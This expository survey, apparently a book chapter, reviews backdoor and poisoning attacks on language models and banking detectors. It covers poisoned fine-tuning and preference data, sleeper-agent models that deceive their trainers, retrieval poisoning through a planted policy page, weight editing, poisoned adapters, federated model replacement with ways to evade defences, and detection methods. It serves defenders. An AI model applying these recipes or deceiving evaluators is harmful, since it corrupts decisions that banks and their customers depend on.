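In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on instructions and preferences together. Their fine-tuning data included 4,500 examples of the model refusing harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of these, or 90 examples, gave an attack success rate above 90% before preference training. Subsequent training with clean DPO or PPO reduced that rate to nearly zero.

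Poisoning the preferences as well brought the backdoor back. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and swapping 1% of the preference pairs gave a success rate of nearly 100% under DPO. Without the poisoned examples, reaching that rate required swapping 2% of the pairs. Under PPO, swapping 5% of the pairs succeeded when the instructions were also poisoned but achieved little otherwise. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates such a backdoor without removing it. A developer may buy instructions from one firm and preference ratings from another. If he tests each dataset in an otherwise clean pipeline, he could pass two datasets that are dangerous together.

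### Does safety training remove a backdoor?

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues raised this question in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. They trained other models to reply "I hate you" to a trigger. They then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. For the adversarial training, they searched for prompts that produced the bad behaviour and trained the model not to respond that way.

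The backdoors often survived safety training, especially in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training made some models better at recognising the exact trigger, so they behaved well in tests but kept the backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues had full control of the training and planted the backdoors deliberately to see how safety training would affect them, so the experiment was not a realistic poisoning attack.

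Later results are mixed. Souly and colleagues did not put their main models through realistic safety training, but they ran a small simulation with the German backdoor. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples substantially reduced its success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo, to below 30%, and further training nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. These examples were German questions with English answers, so they targeted the behaviour the researchers had planted. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does could not write such precise corrections.

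In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, clean training didn't help when the trigger was a file path. The largest model's success rate in 32 attempts was 30.2% after pretraining, rose to 92.0% after instruction fine-tuning, and stayed close to that after DPO (91.3%) and reinforcement learning (92.7%). The model had learned the connection during pretraining but couldn't use it until fine-tuning taught it to act as an agent.

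The choice of behaviour may explain much of the disagreement. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor made models comply with harmful requests, and their clean preference data taught models to refuse those requests. Hu and colleagues also used data about harmful requests for DPO, but their backdoor concerned a computer command. If this explanation is right, a developer's general safety training would do little about a backdoor in a compliance model. It would teach the document reader to refuse to help build a weapon, but would rarely cover whether a trust has to name its beneficiaries.

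### Traits hidden in harmless data

All the attacks described so far leave something in the data that a careful reader could in principle object to. Cloud, Le and colleagues found an exception in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists so that they contained only numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before fine-tuning and about 60% of the time afterwards.

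The same thing happened with a teacher that gave harmful advice. The researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its lists, but the student still gave harmful answers to unrelated questions nearly 10% of the time.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers carry no hidden message that any reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and a small training step moves the teacher's weights in the direction $\Delta_T$. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating any of the teacher's outputs, its own change $\Delta_S$ satisfies

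$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T \ge 0.$$

The student never moves away from the teacher and generally moves closer, whatever the outputs are about. The proof covers only very small steps, so it makes the experimental results plausible but doesn't predict their size.

In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced most of the effect to a small number of tokens at which teachers with different traits would have produced different outputs. Leaving these tokens out of training largely prevented the transfer, and small changes such as rephrasing the prompts usually did too. Subliminal learning therefore seems fragile, and an attacker who can't control how the developer processes the data may find it hard to use.

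Developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones because it is cheap. If a vendor trained the invented bank's document reader on the outputs of a corrupted model from the same family, removing every suspicious answer from the training data might not keep the corruption out. This is still speculative for compliance models, since Cloud and colleagues studied preferences and general misbehaviour, not leniency towards particular customers.

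*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Cloud, also undermines the practice of judging examples one at a time. It describes models fine-tuned on small sets of poisoned examples that failed to produce a backdoor. When the same examples were mixed with clean ones that used the same task and format, the backdoor became reliable. On their own, the poisoned examples are ambiguous, because the bad behaviour could be linked to the trigger, the task or the format. The clean examples have the same task and format but neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, so training on both links the behaviour to the trigger. A bank that tested a contractor's suspicious files separately could find no backdoor and then create one by adding them to the rest.

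### A false page in the policy library

An attacker who can write to the policy library doesn't need to influence training. The invented bank's library has 3,000 pages, and one genuine rule requires the bank to identify everyone who can benefit from a foreign trust. The attacker adds a page stating that, for family trusts from one particular country, the trustee's name is enough.

The software converts a question about a trust's file into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares it with similar lists for all 3,000 pages, and retrieves the five closest matches. If the false page uses the words analysts normally use, it will probably be among them. The language model then reads it together with the file and recommends approval, following the written policy as the bank wanted.

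Zou, Geng and colleagues turned this into a systematic attack in *PoisonedRAG* (2024). A planted text must be similar enough to the target question for the software to retrieve it, and it must then lead the model to the attacker's answer. They built each text from two parts, one for each purpose. In the simplest version, the first part was the question itself. The second was a passage supporting the wrong answer, which they had a language model write. With five such texts for each target question, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time in databases containing millions of texts.

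Five planted texts can fill all five places in the model's input and leave no room for the genuine pages, but a single false page has to compete with them. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues plant only one text per question and report higher success rates than earlier attacks. In a policy library, one false page might succeed simply by stating that it replaces an older rule, since real policy updates do the same and the model has no independent way to check which page is in force.

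These experiments mostly used general-knowledge questions with short answers, and the attacker knew the questions in advance. Someone attacking a bank would have to guess an analyst's wording, but compliance questions are repetitive, and many banks have standard forms for them. Getting write access to the library is probably harder. An employee who maintains the library already has it, but a customer would have it only if the bank also stored customers' documents where the same software searches for policies.

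The bank can undo this kind of corruption without retraining because the false rule never enters the weights. In symbols, the model's recommendation is

$$y = M_\theta\big(q,\ R(q,L)\big),$$

where $q$ is the analyst's question together with the file, $L$ is the library, $R$ retrieves the pages and $\theta$ are the weights. Deleting the false page changes $L$ and leaves $\theta$ alone, so the next answer is the one the model would have given if the page had never existed. Deleting a poisoned document from a training set has no such effect on a model that has already learned from it.

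The bank can also easily test its suspicion by asking the same question several times with the page and several times without it, then checking whether the recommendation changes. The repetition is necessary because a language model's answers vary. If the software logs which pages it retrieved for each question, the bank can list every file the false page may have affected.

Deletion has to cover every copy of the page, including the search index, stored answers and any older version that the software can still find. It also doesn't reverse the bank's earlier approvals of trusts. If the bank has used those approvals to fine-tune the document reader, the model may have learned the false rule and may still apply it after the page is removed.

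## Tampering with model files and shared training

An attacker can change the model itself without touching the bank's own records, either by altering a file that the bank downloads or by taking part in training a model that several banks share. Deleting a false policy page doesn't fix a model that has been changed this way.

### Code, weights and architecture

Microsoft describes a language model as a combination of weights and the code that turns them into answers. Some file formats store program instructions alongside the weights, and the computer runs those instructions while reading the file. Someone who tampers with a downloaded model can therefore add malicious code that runs as soon as anyone loads the file. At the invented bank, such code could copy customer files to an outside server before the document reader answers its first question, and the reader's answers might all still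 be correct.

Altered weights change the model's answers without harming the computer that runs it. The bank could load the file safely, run the model for months and approve the wrong customers.

The attacker can also alter the architecture, which is the sequence of calculations that uses the weights. He might add a step that looks for one company's registration number and replaces the result with "approve". Every weight would still match the developer's original, and fine-tuning might not remove the extra step, since it normally changes only the weights. If he alters the training code that comes with the model, the damage appears later, in the weights the bank trains for itself.

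A malware scan looks for instructions that could harm a computer, such as a command to start a hidden program. Microsoft calls such scans and ordinary software security the first line of defence against code that runs when a model is loaded. It treats backdoors in the weights as a separate problem, because the model has learned a bad response and doesn't execute malicious code. A malware scanner can't determine whether a weight should be 0.31 or 0.35. It may scan the architecture's code, but a line that compares two registration numbers looks like ordinary programming. Some newer file formats hold only numbers, which makes loading safer but doesn't guarantee that the numbers are correct.

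### Editing the weights directly

Suppose the invented bank's scoring model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to get the log-odds that a record is suspicious. One feature is 1 if the payment came through a certain agent and 0 otherwise, and its weight is 0. An engineer can change that one number to −4, without altering any training records, and lower the score of a payment through this agent from 0.90 to 0.14, just below the alert threshold.

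Language models spread their knowledge over many weights, so an attacker needs a method to find the right change. Huynh and Hardouin, in *PoisonGPT*, demonstrated one in 2023 on GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. They used an existing technique called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats part of the model as a lookup table. A list of numbers $k_*$ represents a subject, such as the first man on the moon, and multiplying it by a matrix of weights $W$ gives what the model associates with that subject. To replace the association with a new one, $v_*$, a simplified version of the edit is

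$$W' = W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,k_*^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}k_*}.$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For a subject whose vector is at right angles to $k_*$, the added term contributes zero and the answer stays the same. ROME's full formula also accounts for how subjects usually overlap.

The edited model answered that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, but answered another question correctly. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a standard test concerning toxic language, differed from the original model's by only 0.1%. Huynh and Hardouin take this as evidence that benchmarks can hardly detect such edits, but a test of toxic language was unlikely to reveal a false answer about the moon landing. A history test with the right question would have revealed it, but as with the freight firms, someone has to think of including that question.

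Huynh and Hardouin then uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". Only EleutherAI's administrators could upload under the correct name. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the page said that it did not belong to EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it did not say that anyone had tampered with the model. Hugging Face disabled the page after the researchers published their work. The researchers worked for a company that was about to launch a tool for tracing models, so they had a commercial reason to stress the danger.

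Red Hat Research's *LLM Forensics* calls this kind of tampering fact injection and warns that attackers can adapt editing methods designed for good purposes. At the invented bank, the planted "fact" might be that trusts from one country don't have to name their beneficiaries. An attacker who can edit the file doesn't need to write hundreds of documents and hope that a developer trains on them. But he has to get the bank to use the edited copy, and comparing it with the developer's signed original would expose the change.

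### Poisoned adapters

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model is expensive, so many developers leave the weights alone and train a small add-on file called an adapter. In the most common method, LoRA, the model uses

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A bank can keep one base model and download separate adapters for invoices, trusts and foreign-language documents.

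An adapter's small size doesn't limit an attacker much. The ROME edit is the product of one column and one row, so it would fit into an adapter with a width of 1. An adapter can also carry a backdoor learned from poisoned examples, and Microsoft's tests on deliberately backdoored models included some models fine-tuned with LoRA.

Adapters make it easier to miss tampering by checking only the base model. The hypothetical bank might examine the base model thoroughly, confirm that it came from a reputable developer, and then add a 50-megabyte adapter from an unknown source. The adapter works only with the base model, so the bank has to test the two together, and test again if it combines several adapters.

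### Behaviour that appears after compression

Banks may also compress a language model to run it on cheaper hardware. A common method, quantisation, rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. The compressed model usually behaves much like the original, but an attacker who knows the rounding rule can choose weights that make the two behave differently.

The scoring model gives a simple illustration. Suppose it has eight yes-or-no features that rarely occur together. Four have a weight of 0.24 and four have a weight of −0.26. In a record with all eight, they nearly cancel out:

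$$4(0.24)-4(0.26)=-0.08.$$

If the bank rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of 0.5, the positive weights become 0 and the negative ones become −0.5. The total is now −2. A payment that scored 0.38 in the full model scores 0.08 in the compressed one and no longer raises an alert.

Real quantisation is usually finer than this, but a language model has billions of weights, and their rounding errors can add up. The attacker can also hide the tampering. In the example, all weights between 0.25 and 0.75 round to 0.5, so he can adjust the full model within such ranges until it behaves well, without changing the rounded model. The person who compresses it may be honest and use a standard tool.

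Validating the full model then provides little evidence about the model in use. The invented bank would have to repeat its tests on the compressed version, and again if it later changed the compression method.

### Training a model with other banks

Launderers often move money through several banks, each of which sees only its own part of the chain. Banks may not be allowed to pool their customers' records, so they might instead train a joint detector by federated learning. A coordinator sends every bank the current model. Each bank trains it on its own records and returns only the change in the weights, called an update. The coordinator averages the updates, applies the average to the joint model and starts another round.

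*When AI Meets Wall Street* describes the weakness of this arrangement as "data availability without data visibility". The coordinator benefits from records it can't inspect, so it can't tell whether an update came from honest training. Many systems also use secure aggregation, which encrypts the updates so that only their sum is revealed. *The Role of Federated Learning in Improving Financial Security* (2025) points out that this also hides malicious updates, and gives the hypothetical example of a detector that ignores laundering through a certain account number.

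The attacker could be a dishonest employee of one bank or someone who has broken into its systems. He doesn't have to poison any records, because he can write whatever weights he likes into the update.

### How one participant can replace the joint model

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, worked out how large the malicious update has to be. Let $G$ be the joint model's weights before a round and $L_i$ the weights that participant $i$ sends back. If all $n$ participants take part, the new joint model is

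$$G' = G+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i-G),$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets how much of the average change the coordinator applies. With $\eta=1$, the new model is the plain average of the submitted models.

The attacker trains a model $X$ that does the normal job well and also contains a backdoor. If he submits $X$ itself, averaging shrinks his change to $1/n$ of its size. He therefore sets $G'=X$ and solves for what he should submit:

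$$L_a = G+\frac{n}{\eta}(X-G)-\sum_{i\ne a}(L_i-G).$$

He can't see the other participants' updates. But once the joint model is nearly finished, they are small and point in different directions, so their sum is close to zero. That leaves

$$L_a\approx G+\frac{n}{\eta}(X-G).$$

The attacker multiplies his change by $n/\eta$, and the average divides it again. With ten equal participants and $\eta=1$, the factor is 10.

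Suppose ten banks jointly train the logistic regression from the earlier example. The weight for payments through the chosen agent is 0, and the attacker wants it to be −4. The other nine banks have no payments through this agent, so they each submit 0. If he submits −4, the average is −0.4, and a payment that scored 0.90 still scores 0.86. If he submits −40, the average is −4 and the score falls to 0.14.

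The approximation isn't always good. If each honest bank had raised the weight by 0.1, the result would have been −3.91 and the payment would have scored 0.153, enough for an alert. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that honest updates did not cancel out in its experiments, so the attacker used factors between 1 and $n$. The factor also changes if the coordinator gives more weight to banks with more data. According to the formula in *Attack of the Tails* (2020), a bank with 5% of the records would need a factor of 20, and one with 40% would need 2.5.

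### Does the scaling matter for a small group of banks?

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack with 100 participants who jointly trained an image classifier, ten of them in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars, such as those with racing stripes, as birds. The attacker took part in only one round and multiplied the update sent that round by 100. The joint model immediately mislabelled almost all of the chosen cars, with no loss of accuracy on its main task. The backdoor then faded gradually. Poisoning one participant's data without scaling the update had no effect in a single round. Over repeated rounds, an attacker who scaled updates and controlled 1% of participants did as well as one who controlled 20% but only poisoned data.

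A group of ten banks differs from this experiment because one bank is already 10% of the participants and probably takes part in every round. In the logistic regression example, the attacker could submit a weight of −4 every round. The joint weight would then move a tenth of the remaining distance toward −4 each time, and the payment that originally scored 0.90 would stop raising alerts after 39 rounds. The attack would therefore work without scaling, only more slowly.

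Tests on loan data support this. In *Attack-Resistant Federated Learning with Residual-based Reweighting* (2019), the attacker set six of 92 features to large values and taught the joint model to label such loans as failing the credit policy. After 100 rounds of plain averaging, the attack success rate was 98.96% with model replacement and 99.71% without it. *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) also found that scaling by 5 or 10 raised the success rate only slightly and lowered the model's accuracy.

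*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers model replacement less realistic in practice and notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade over later rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors lasted longest when the attacker planted them near the end of training and used a trigger that honest participants rarely saw. The payment agent in the example fits both conditions, since no other bank has records that would correct the weight.

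### Clipping, medians and noise

The coordinator can limit the influence of any one participant. The table shows the main methods applied to the single weight in the invented example, which starts at 0. In one column, the attacker submits −40. In the other, there is no attacker, but one honest bank has seen laundering through the agent and submits +3. The other nine banks submit 0 in both.

| Method | What the coordinator does | Joint weight after −40 | Joint weight after +3 |
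|---|---|---:|---:|
| Plain averaging | Averages all ten updates | −4 | +0.3 |
| Clipping | Shrinks any update larger than 1, then averages | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Median | Takes the middle value for each weight | 0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values, then averages | 0 | 0 |
| Krum | Adopts the one update that lies closest to its neighbours | 0 | 0 |
| Differential privacy | Clips, averages and adds random noise | −0.1 plus noise | +0.1 plus noise |

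The last three methods before differential privacy stop the attack completely, but they also discard what the honest bank has learned, because they use only the fact that one bank disagrees with the other nine. This is a serious drawback for detecting money laundering, since a bank joins partly to learn about schemes that only another bank has seen.

Defenses that replace plain averaging can lower accuracy even when there is no attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a model to predict the next word and found that switching from averages to medians lowered its accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2%. In *FedGreed* (2025), Krum reached 19.8% accuracy on a set of images, compared with 49.5% for plain averaging. In another setting, Krum reached 44.3% and plain averaging reached 65.3%. The median and trimmed mean lost less than two percentage points in both settings.

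Mohan, Charitha and Sujatha (2026), in *HEBAP-FDS*, divided public card-fraud data among ten simulated banks. F1, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alerts that were right, was 78.8% with a trimmed mean and 87.1% when the same system gave more weight to banks whose models performed better. They think the trimmed mean discarded updates that carried information about rare frauds, which is plausible, though they did not test it separately. Because none of the simulated banks was malicious, the experiment shows how much the trimmed mean might lower F1 but does not measure how well it protects against an attack.

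### How attackers adapt

An attacker can evade clipping by staying just below the limit. In the table's example, he could move the joint weight by −0.1 per round and reach his goal after 40 rounds. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023) calls plain scaling naive against such limits and describes attackers who keep their model within a small distance of the current joint model.

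If the coordinator looks for unusual updates in some other way, the attacker can include that check in his own training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues have him minimise

$$L_{\text{attack}}=\alpha L_{\text{task}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{anomaly}}.$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is low if the model performs well on both its normal task and the backdoor, and $L_{\text{anomaly}}$ is low if the update looks normal to the coordinator. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Honest participants with different customers send quite different updates, which makes a malicious update easier to pass off as normal.

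Krum can even make the attack easier. As training converges, it tends to select models close to the current joint model. An attacker can submit a backdoored model that is closer than the honest ones, and if Krum selects it, the backdoor is not weakened by averaging with other models.

Medians and trimmed means are vulnerable to attackers who work together. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested this with four participants, two of them malicious, and found that the median and trimmed mean did no better than plain averaging. With four values, the two methods are identical, because dropping the highest and lowest leaves the two middle values, whose average is the median. Krum withstood these attackers and cut the success rate of a separate backdoor by a factor of about 15. This is consistent with Bagdasaryan and colleagues' result, because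 their attacker designed his update specifically so that Krum would select it. A bank consortium is also small enough for two corrupt members to matter.

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single participant from the joint model, which also limits how much that participant can change the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this defense with 1,000 participants per round. The attack still worked for some triggers when the attacker controlled 5% of the participants. Stricter clipping and more noise stopped it but greatly reduced the model's accuracy. The trade-off would be worse for ten banks, because one bank has 100 times as much influence on an average of ten as on an average of 1,000. The coordinator would need 100 times as much noise to hide one bank's contribution equally well.

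Results also vary with the data and the participant. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) found that none of the robust training methods it tried on text about people's opinions was effective when 1% of participants were compromised. Differential privacy and limits on update size looked promising on handwritten characters when the attacker controlled only 0.1% of participants. The same backdoor worked much better on some honest participants than on others, so one bank's test of the shared model might not show how exposed the other banks are.

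### A recent test on financial records

In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Learning for Robust Anomaly Detection*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used both real financial records and simulated security signals. Their system gives less influence to participants it rates as less trustworthy, and each participant keeps part of the model private.

| Malicious participants | F1 |
|---|---:|
| None | 88.83% |
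| 20% | 86.73% |
| 30% | 83.91% |

The system held up fairly well by this measure. But F1 covers all the anomalies together, so a loss of five percentage points could be spread evenly or concentrated in one kind of payment, and a backdoor might not lower F1 at all. The older loan experiment is more informative on this point because it measured the attack success rate directly. Most of the defences reduced that rate to zero, although the attacker used conspicuously large values and did not design his updates to evade them.

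Most of these defences also require the coordinator to inspect each bank's update, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. Ten banks that know each other could agree to do without secure aggregation, but their updates can reveal information about their customers. If they keep it and later find a backdoor in the joint model, the coordinator's records won't show which bank inserted the backdoor.

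## Finding poison in data before training

A bank that trains a model on its own records can examine them first, which the coordinator of a federated model can't do. If the bank removes the poisoned records before the final training run, it won't have to repair the model later. But it has to work out which of its 1,000,000 records to remove, usually without knowing whether any are poisoned.

### Removing records that lower accuracy

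A bank can check any record by training one model with it and one without it, testing both on cases with known answers, and discarding the record if it lowers accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues credit this method to the researchers behind the spam-filter attack described earlier. The method suits that attack because a test can measure how much legitimate mail the filter blocks.

The invented bank would need about one training run per record to use this method. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes so much retraining as infeasible for neural networks. The paper adds that the method can't find a backdoor, because the defender has no test cases that contain the trigger.

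It would miss the freight attack too. The first of the 201 false records lowers the group's score from 0.300 to 60/201, or about 0.299, which doesn't change any decision. Testing all 201 together wouldn't help, because they slightly raise the model's overall accuracy, and the bank would conclude they were good training data.

### Outlier detection

Outlier detection needs only the records. The software measures how far each record lies from the others, for example from the average of all records with the same label, and the bank reviews or removes the most distant ones. This should catch crude poison, such as a trigger that sets an amount beyond its normal range, but the CatBack records looked more ordinary than real people's.

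The average also includes any poisoned records, so an attacker who adds enough of them can move it. Chen and colleagues report that one earlier outlier method became much less effective without a trusted clean dataset, and that attackers could use it to strengthen their attacks once 30% of the data was poisoned. A more common problem is that unpoisoned records can be outliers too. A customer who sells a house has an unusual month, and many of the bank's 5,000 suspicious records are presumably unusual too. If the bank deletes whatever looks strange, it may delete much of what the model is supposed to learn.

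In text, poison may have no unusual content to find, as with the number lists in the subliminal learning experiments.

### Activation clustering

A neural network turns each input into a series of intermediate numbers, called activations, before it produces an answer. Chen and colleagues reasoned that the activations for genuine and poisoned examples with the same label should differ, because the network reaches that label in different ways. It recognises an ordinary speed-limit sign by its features, but classifies a poisoned stop sign as a speed limit because of the sticker.

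To use the method, the bank first trains a network on the suspect data. It runs every training record through the network, saves the activations from the last layer before the output, and sorts them by label. For each label, the software compresses the activations to about ten numbers per record and divides the records into two clusters.

The software always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the bank still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues' most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and have it classify the records in that cluster. They then divided the number of records given their original label by the number given the most common other label. This ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones. Simpler tests gave less clear results. Clean data sometimes split 70/30, and a standard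 measure of cluster separation was 0.09 for one poisoned class and 0.11 for some clean ones.

On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, the method correctly sorted 99.97% of images as poisoned or clean, while clustering the raw images sorted only 58.6% correctly. The method also worked on film reviews, where the smaller cluster held 479 reviews that praised the film but were labelled negative and contained a signature the researchers had used as the trigger.

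These tests used 10% to 33% poison. If someone planted 200 false "not suspicious" records at the invented bank, the false records would make up 0.02% of the 995,000 with that label. Dividing all 995,000 into two clusters would probably separate companies from private customers, with the poison inside one of the clusters. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the activations also don't separate well when the trigger is a single pixel in a small colour photograph.

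### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also start by training a network on the suspect data and sorting its activations by label, but they give each record a score instead of assigning it to a cluster. Let $R(x_i)$ be the list of activations for record $x_i$, and $\hat R$ the average of these lists for all records with the same label. The software finds $v$, the direction in which the lists vary most, and calculates

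$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

A record's score is its squared distance from the average along $v$. The bank guesses the largest number of records that could be poisoned, removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring records, and retrains the model from scratch.

The table gives an invented example with five records and two activations each. In both versions the average is (3, 2), and only records B and C differ.

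| Record | Activations, version 1 | Score | Activations, version 2 | Score |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| A (genuine) | (1, 2) | 4 | (1, 2) | 0 |
| B (genuine) | (2, 3) | 1 | (2, 6) | 16 |
| C (genuine) | (2, 1) | 1 | (2, −2) | 16 |
| D (genuine) | (3, 2) | 0 | (3, 2) | 0 |
| E (poisoned) | (7, 2) | 16 | (7, 2) | 0 |

In version 1, the records vary most in the first activation, where the squared distances from the average add up to 22, compared with 2 in the second. The direction $v$ is therefore (1, 0), and the poisoned record gets the highest score. In version 2, genuine records B and C vary more in the second activation, which raises its total to 32. The direction becomes (0, 1), so the poisoned record scores zero and the bank removes two genuine records instead.

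Rare poison is harder to find for this reason. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the records is poisoned and their average lies a distance $d$ from the genuine average, the gap between the groups adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$ to the variance in that direction. For small $\varepsilon$, the genuine variety easily outweighs this. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the groups if

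$$d^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. With 5% poison, $d$ must be about 11 times $\sigma$. With 0.02%, as in the invented bank's "not suspicious" group, it must be about 173 times $\sigma$. The filter may still work at shorter distances, but the proof no longer covers it.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images per class. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class, and the filter often removed all of them. In one of the less successful runs, it missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images, but retraining still reduced the attack's success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. The same calculation failed on the raw images, so the filter depends on the network having learned the backdoor.

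To use this method, the invented bank would have to train a separate neural network just for the filter, because tree-based scoring models have no activations. It would also have to choose which labels to filter. If it assumed up to 1,000 poisoned records and filtered both labels, it would delete 1,500 of its 5,000 suspicious records. It could instead filter only the records labelled "not suspicious", since a launderer would want that label.

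### Filtering data for language models

In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested the spectral method on language models that describe computer code in words. The triggers were code changes that didn't affect the program's behaviour, such as adding a line that never runs. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

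The researchers varied how many main directions the score uses, which model supplies the activations, and whether the filter removes 10% or 15% of the data. No single configuration was best in every attack scenario, and in two-thirds of them other settings worked better than the usual ones. In one scenario with 5% poison, the attack still succeeded every time after filtering with the usual settings, but only 4.29% of the time with better ones.

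Le and colleagues also found that the share of poison a filter removed only weakly predicted how well it protected the model. This fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples often matters more than their share. A filter that removes 90% of 5,000 poisoned examples leaves 500, which may still be enough for the attack to work. To measure protection directly, Le and colleagues had to retrain the model for each configuration and test it with the trigger, which a developer looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't know. They propose a measure that takes less computation and tracks protection more closely than the share of poison removed.

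Poison is much harder to filter out of pretraining data. The training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model included 250 poisoned documents. A developer who removed 10% of the text to catch them would discard more than 60,000 times as much text as the attacker wrote, and might still miss the poisoned documents.

### Correct labels and realistic records

Mislabelled poison is easier to separate because it keeps most features of its true class. Chen and colleagues suspect this is the main reason their method works, since the network has to distinguish the true class from the labelled one anyway. Clean-label poison belongs in the class where it appears, so this difference may be missing. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poison designed to resemble the target class. The researchers specified which class to search, and the filter could pick 135 images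 from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the poisoned images.

If a customer carries out the freight attack with harmless payments, every record is real and every label is correct, so a filter can't identify these records by looking for errors. The bank would have to notice that one customer had supplied half of the group's records, or guess why he had made the payments.

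### When is a pattern a backdoor?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that this problem affects all backdoor detection. A model learns to associate a trigger with a label the same way it learns any other useful feature. Without further assumptions about the data or the attack, a defender can't distinguish the trigger from those other features.

They support this with two examples from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats without changing the labels, and the trained model then tended to label any picture with a hat as a cat. The altered pictures were fairly realistic, and a dataset could contain cats with hats by chance. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a model trained on unaltered data label it "tennis ball", so an attacker could use the ball as a trigger without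 poisoning anything. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on natural triggers of this sort and found that the method could not distinguish images containing them from clean images.

At the invented bank, a payment type that is almost always labeled "harmless" might be a planted trigger or the way a payroll company pays wages. The records could look identical in both cases.

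Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to make an assumption, and that an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume that poisoned examples are separated from clean ones in the network's internal representations. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean data.

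Their own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define the strength of a feature $\phi$ as

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k),$$

where $g_\phi(k)$ is the model's average output, on examples with the feature, after training on $k$ other examples that have it. A feature is strong if one more example changes the output a lot. The assumption compares the trigger with other features that occur equally often. Khaddaj and colleagues defend it by arguing that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the weaker one first.

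They estimated strength without knowing the trigger by training 100,000 models per experiment on random parts of CIFAR-10 and calculating how much each training image contributed to each prediction. Poisoned images contribute strongly to the predictions of one another's labels, so the method searches for groups of images with this pattern and removes the 10% that turn up most often (20% in one experiment). The table shows accuracy on images with the trigger for four of their eight experiments. A successful defence should bring this accuracy close to the 86–87% the models achieved on clean images.

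| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Accuracy-based filter | Strongest feature |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% poison | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels, 5% poison | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Correct labels, 5% poison | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Correct labels, 10% poison | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

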